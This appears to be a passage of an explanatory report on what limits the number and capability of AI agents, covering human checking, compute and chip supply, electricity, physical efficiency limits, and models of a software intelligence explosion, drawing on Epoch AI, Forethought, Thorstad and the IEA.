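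Scientists outside the AI companies also supervise their AI tools. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that they ask for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they do so more often when the request takes more expertise. This suggests that harder work will take more human attention per task, at least until scientists trust the output more.

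### Ways around these limits

Simulation can replace some experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 battery materials a week, and one of them works. If agents first simulate thousands of candidates and send only the most promising, perhaps five of the 20 will work, so the laboratory finds five times as many with the same equipment. However good the screening, it can't find more than 20 a week. DeBardeleben also warns that a simulation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, so laboratories have to keep measuring to learn where they can trust it.

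Robots let agents do physical work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes laboratories that offer physical experiments as programmable services, which an agent can order much as it calls other software. Robots can work through the night, but they don't make the cells in their dishes divide faster. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and much less in fieldwork or at a large telescope. Robots add to K in the formula, but only after somebody builds them.

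AI could shorten clinical trials, but only in part. Trials are often delayed by the search for patients, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could find suitable ones sooner by reading health records. But a trial that has to follow its patients for two years would still take at least that long, even if AI found them all in a day.

Agents can also check one another's work, which saves human attention. Suppose 20 of 100 reports written by agents each contain a mistake, and a second agent catches 80% of the mistakes it can see. If it can see them all, four bad reports get through. If half the mistakes come from a blind spot that both agents share, it catches only eight of the other ten, and 12 bad reports get through. A checker built on a different model should share fewer blind spots, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text.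 A person may still have to check a sample of the results, partly to find out how often the checker is wrong.

Checking is easiest where a program can do it with certainty. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can verify, confirms every step of a proof. A mathematician then only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which takes no longer for a proof of a million lines than for one of a hundred. DeBardeleben gives an example from network design, the problem of connecting as many points as possible when each point can have only a few links and the route between any two points must be short. A program can check any proposed network exactly. In 2026, researchers had broken 192 records by 7 October, across 80 of the 126 versions of the problem that a public table tracks, though the table alone can't show how much of this was due to AI.

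Mathematicians can still fall behind AI's output. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but people have to review the others and work out what all of them mean for the rest of mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also raises the problem of how to sustain peer review. Choosing the problems takes judgement too. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

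Most office work is harder to check than a proof and easier to check than a clinical trial. Suppose an agent sorts 200 customer complaints to find what caused them. A program can confirm that every complaint was sorted and that the totals add up, but not that the agent found the real causes, because nobody has written down exactly what would count as one. Somebody may have to call a few of the customers to check.

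## How far the resources behind agents can grow

Capable agents could raise the limit on their own numbers by increasing the supply of scarce resources or reducing the amount each agent uses. They could earn money to buy more chips, write software that lets each chip run more agents, design better chips, and eventually direct robots that build chip factories. Each is a feedback loop, because the additional agents could do more of the same work. If the loops ran quickly, today's budgets would be a poor guide to the number of agents a few years from now.

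### Earning money to pay for chips

Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour to run and earns $15. If it spends each week's earnings on agent time for the following week, the population grows by half every week, and after a year one agent has become 1.5^52, or 1.4 billion. This assumes there are always idle chips to rent at $10 an hour. Once all the chips are busy, the agents have to outbid one another, and the price rises towards $15. At that price, everything the agents earn goes to the chip owners, and the agents have no profit to reinvest.

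AI companies already run a loop of this kind, with investors adding to what customers pay. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies can grow this fast partly because they still use only a minority of the world's AI compute. If a company has a tenth of the world's chips and quadruples that number every year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, it would need all of them in a little over five years. Well before then, as Epoch AI points out, its growth would depend on how many chips the world produces.

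Money alone can't raise production very quickly. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Six more doublings would take it to 90%, so spending can't keep doubling for long unless the economy grows much faster. Orders also take time to fill. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

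### Writing better software

Better software can increase the number of agents before factories make more chips. If agents find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the existing chips can run twice as many agents as soon as their owners install the update. The extra agents can then look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next one will probably take more work.

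Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine which effect is stronger in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In their toy example, the chips have room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next steps depend on how quickly papers lose their value:

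| Doubling | Researchers | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | If each takes 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Progress slows down if the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, and speeds up if it grows more slowly.

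Let d be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/d) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work, so

length of the next doubling / length of the last = 2^(1/d) / 2

Progress accelerates if d is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling that takes one month. With a month of 30 days, the formula gives:

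| d | Each doubling compared with the last | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3 doublings, or 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5 doublings, or 32-fold |
| 1 | the same | 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | infinite on day 167 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | infinite on day 102 |

Even when progress slows down, the first year can bring a large improvement.

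Past research gives some idea of d, because people have put growing effort into improving software for decades. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for AI as a whole, because they leave out new abilities and several kinds of improvement multiply one another. Their best guess is about 1 to 4.

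However, the researchers behind those improvements had more and more chips for their experiments. They could also find easy improvements each time computers became powerful enough for a new kind of algorithm, which wouldn't happen if the hardware stayed the same. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range extends both below and above 1, so their condition may or may not hold. The formula also assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much research, which is an overestimate if, as Trammell argues, only a limited number can work usefully on one problem. The recent speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether the condition holds, because the company's compute was also growing rapidly.

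Training a new model also takes time, often several months for the largest. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month training run that agents make 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish in 20 days. If every run is shorter than the last, training delays the loop but doesn't stop it. A company that spent the whole gain on larger models would still wait two months for each one.

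### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. He is responding to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, who take the possibility seriously, but most of the paper also applies to Eth and Davidson.

Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that fast early growth doesn't show that growth will continue through many powers of ten. This is a fair criticism of the estimates of d, which all describe software that people have already written. Eth and Davidson accept that d must eventually fall to zero, since there is presumably some best possible software for a given chip. But they see no reason why that limit should be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research.

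Thorstad also points out that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research effort grew 18-fold.

The chip example can also support the other side. Eighteen-fold growth in effort is about four doublings, and in the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That makes d about 5, far above 1, and Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for computing hardware. So research can become much harder and still satisfy their condition. People did the research in those years, and better chips didn't produce more people, so chip progress didn't accelerate.

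A single bottleneck could also slow the loop. If agents can speed up nine tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. That last tenth is most likely to be training runs and experiments. If thinking can do little to replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits what more thinking can achieve.

Thorstad also objects that ability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, which METR first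 published the following year, are one. The objection also matters less for the size of the population than for the intelligence of each agent. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents, even if no agent is smarter.

The remaining objection is that growth runs into physical constraints. Some transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints affect software indirectly, through the chips it runs on.

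### Designing and making more chips

Agents could improve the supply of chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia or, with robots, by building and running more factories. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats these as separate feedback loops. A better design takes at least several months to reach a data centre, because the chips have to be made and installed. Increasing production takes longer, because a new factory usually takes years to build and needs specialised machines that other factories have to make first.

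Computing power is already growing both because companies are getting more chips and because the chips are getting better. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, because many of them were also newer and more powerful.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that by January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. These chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Stewart reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

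The capacity to run agents has grown faster than total computing capacity, which has grown 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, which means it doubles every five and a half months. If that continued, the world could run about 2,000 times as many agents in five years.

Growth at that rate will be difficult to maintain. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025. The four chip designers that used most of the world's high-bandwidth memory that year also used over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the logic dies, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. In principle, they could have had eight times as many dies if makers of phones and other devices had given up theirs, but they couldn't have turned the extra dies into AI chips without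 more memory and packaging.

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which does this packaging, increased its capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. But in April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

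Finished chips also need electricity, and in the United States a new data centre may wait a long time for a connection to the grid. Some developers plan to burn natural gas on site instead, but the IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. An on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. Despite these delays, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

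### How many agents the electricity could run

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its April report, the IEA expected them to use 950 in 2030. Its newer projection, under governments' stated policies, is roughly 1,000, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average power is

1,000 terawatt-hours / 8,760 hours = 114 gigawatts

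At 20 watts each, this would power 5.7 billion human brains, more than the world's 3.6 billion workers have.

An agent's power use depends on its model, its speed and its chips. NVIDIA reports that one megawatt can support 61,400 agents on GB300 chips, or 2,600 on the older H200s, when they run DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest of the AA-AgentPerf benchmark's target speeds. That is about 16 watts per agent on the GB300s and 385 watts on the H200s.

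| Worker | Power | Number that 114 gigawatts could run |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 5.7 billion |
| Agent on GB300 chips | 16 watts | 7 billion |
| Agent on H200 chips | 385 watts | 300 million |

An agent on the newer chips therefore uses slightly less power than a brain. The gap is wider if the agent works all week, because a brain also uses energy on evenings and weekends. Dividing the brain's weekly energy use by 40 working hours gives 84 watts.

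But 7 billion is too high for a forecast. The benchmark counts only the power drawn by the AI chips and their memory (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). It leaves out cooling, networking and the ordinary processors that run an agent's tools. Data centres also use electricity to store photos, host websites and train models. If the chips that run agents got a third of the electricity, there would be enough for 2.3 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. There would be enough for between 40 and 210 million agents on the best models, using the same ratio as in Epoch AI's chip-based estimates.

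Epoch AI expects the chips shipped by the end of 2027 to be able to run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is already close to 2.3 billion, so if later chips used as much power per agent, electricity could become the tighter limit before 2030.

Later chips will probably use less energy per agent. GB300s ran about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, though part of the gap may come from tuning, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but total demand still rises because agents and other demanding uses can consume hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

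The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. For the number of agents to keep growing 4.6-fold a year on that supply, the energy each agent uses has to fall by a factor of 3.7 every year. Energy efficiency has recently improved that fast, but physics limits how long it can keep doing so.

### The physical limits

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

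energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase roughly 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought converts this into a limit on chips. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps, so Forethought assumes a loss of 10 bits. A joule could then power at most 3 × 10^19 operations. Today's chips perform about 10^13 per joule, so they could become about 3 million times as efficient. If the power each agent needs fell in proportion, 114 gigawatts could run about 20 quadrillion agents.

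Nobody knows how to build such chips. Forethought expects the present kind of chip technology to have room for only a 200-fold improvement. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a *reversible* computer, which can run each step backwards to recover its inputs, could in principle use less energy.

The room for better software is much harder to estimate. Forethought started from the computing a human brain does while a person grows up and learns, about 10^24 operations. It assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29, so if each operation were equally useful, people would learn 100,000 times as efficiently, a gap of five powers of ten. But the brain isn't the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work with living tissue. Forethought estimated that this adds 4 to 10 powers of ten and used the middle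 of that range, 7, for a total of 12.

More chips could multiply the computing power available to agents by about 100,000. AI uses perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Capturing all the sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

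| Source of growth | Room left, in powers of ten |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| Total on Earth | 23 |
| Capturing all the sun's energy | 9 more |

These numbers are rough and come from a research note in which Forethought has limited confidence. The software estimate is the weakest because it measures how efficiently AI could learn, whereas the number of agents depends on how efficiently a trained model can run. Regulation, cost or a lack of demand could stop growth much earlier.

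Still, large errors in these estimates would barely change how long exponential growth could last. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would use up 23 powers of ten of room for growth in about 35 years. An error of three powers of ten would change that by less than five years, and using all the energy of the sun would add only about 14 years.

### Models that reach infinity

Some growth models have no such ceiling and reach infinity on a particular date. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, when each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, the total time is

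2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ...) = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

An endless series of doublings fits into eight months because the model sets no minimum time for a doubling. After 40 doublings, software would be a trillion times as efficient, which is as far as Forethought thinks it could go. In the model, efficiency would become infinite three and a half minutes later, and the next doubling would take only 53 seconds. In that time, an agent writing 40 tokens per second could produce about 2,100 tokens, hardly enough to plan an experiment, let alone run it and check the results.

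Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad describes it, behaves similarly. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

A well-known forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a formula to the history of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The title of their paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November. A simplified version of the formula is

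population = 200 billion / (2026.9 − year)

The growth rate in this formula rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.9 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 7.4 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 105 billion | 8.2 billion |

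On the final date, the formula divides by zero, so its result is undefined. It had stopped matching the real world decades earlier, when people began having fewer children, which the formula left out. Similarly, a model of AI or the economy that reaches infinity has left out something that would become the limit first, such as the time an experiment takes or the energy needed to erase a bit.

Such a model can still be accurate before it fails. Von Foerster's formula was within about 5% of the true population 15 years after he published it. Eth and Davidson's model could likewise hold for the first 10 or 20 doublings, which would be enough to run a thousand or a million times as many agents on the same chips.
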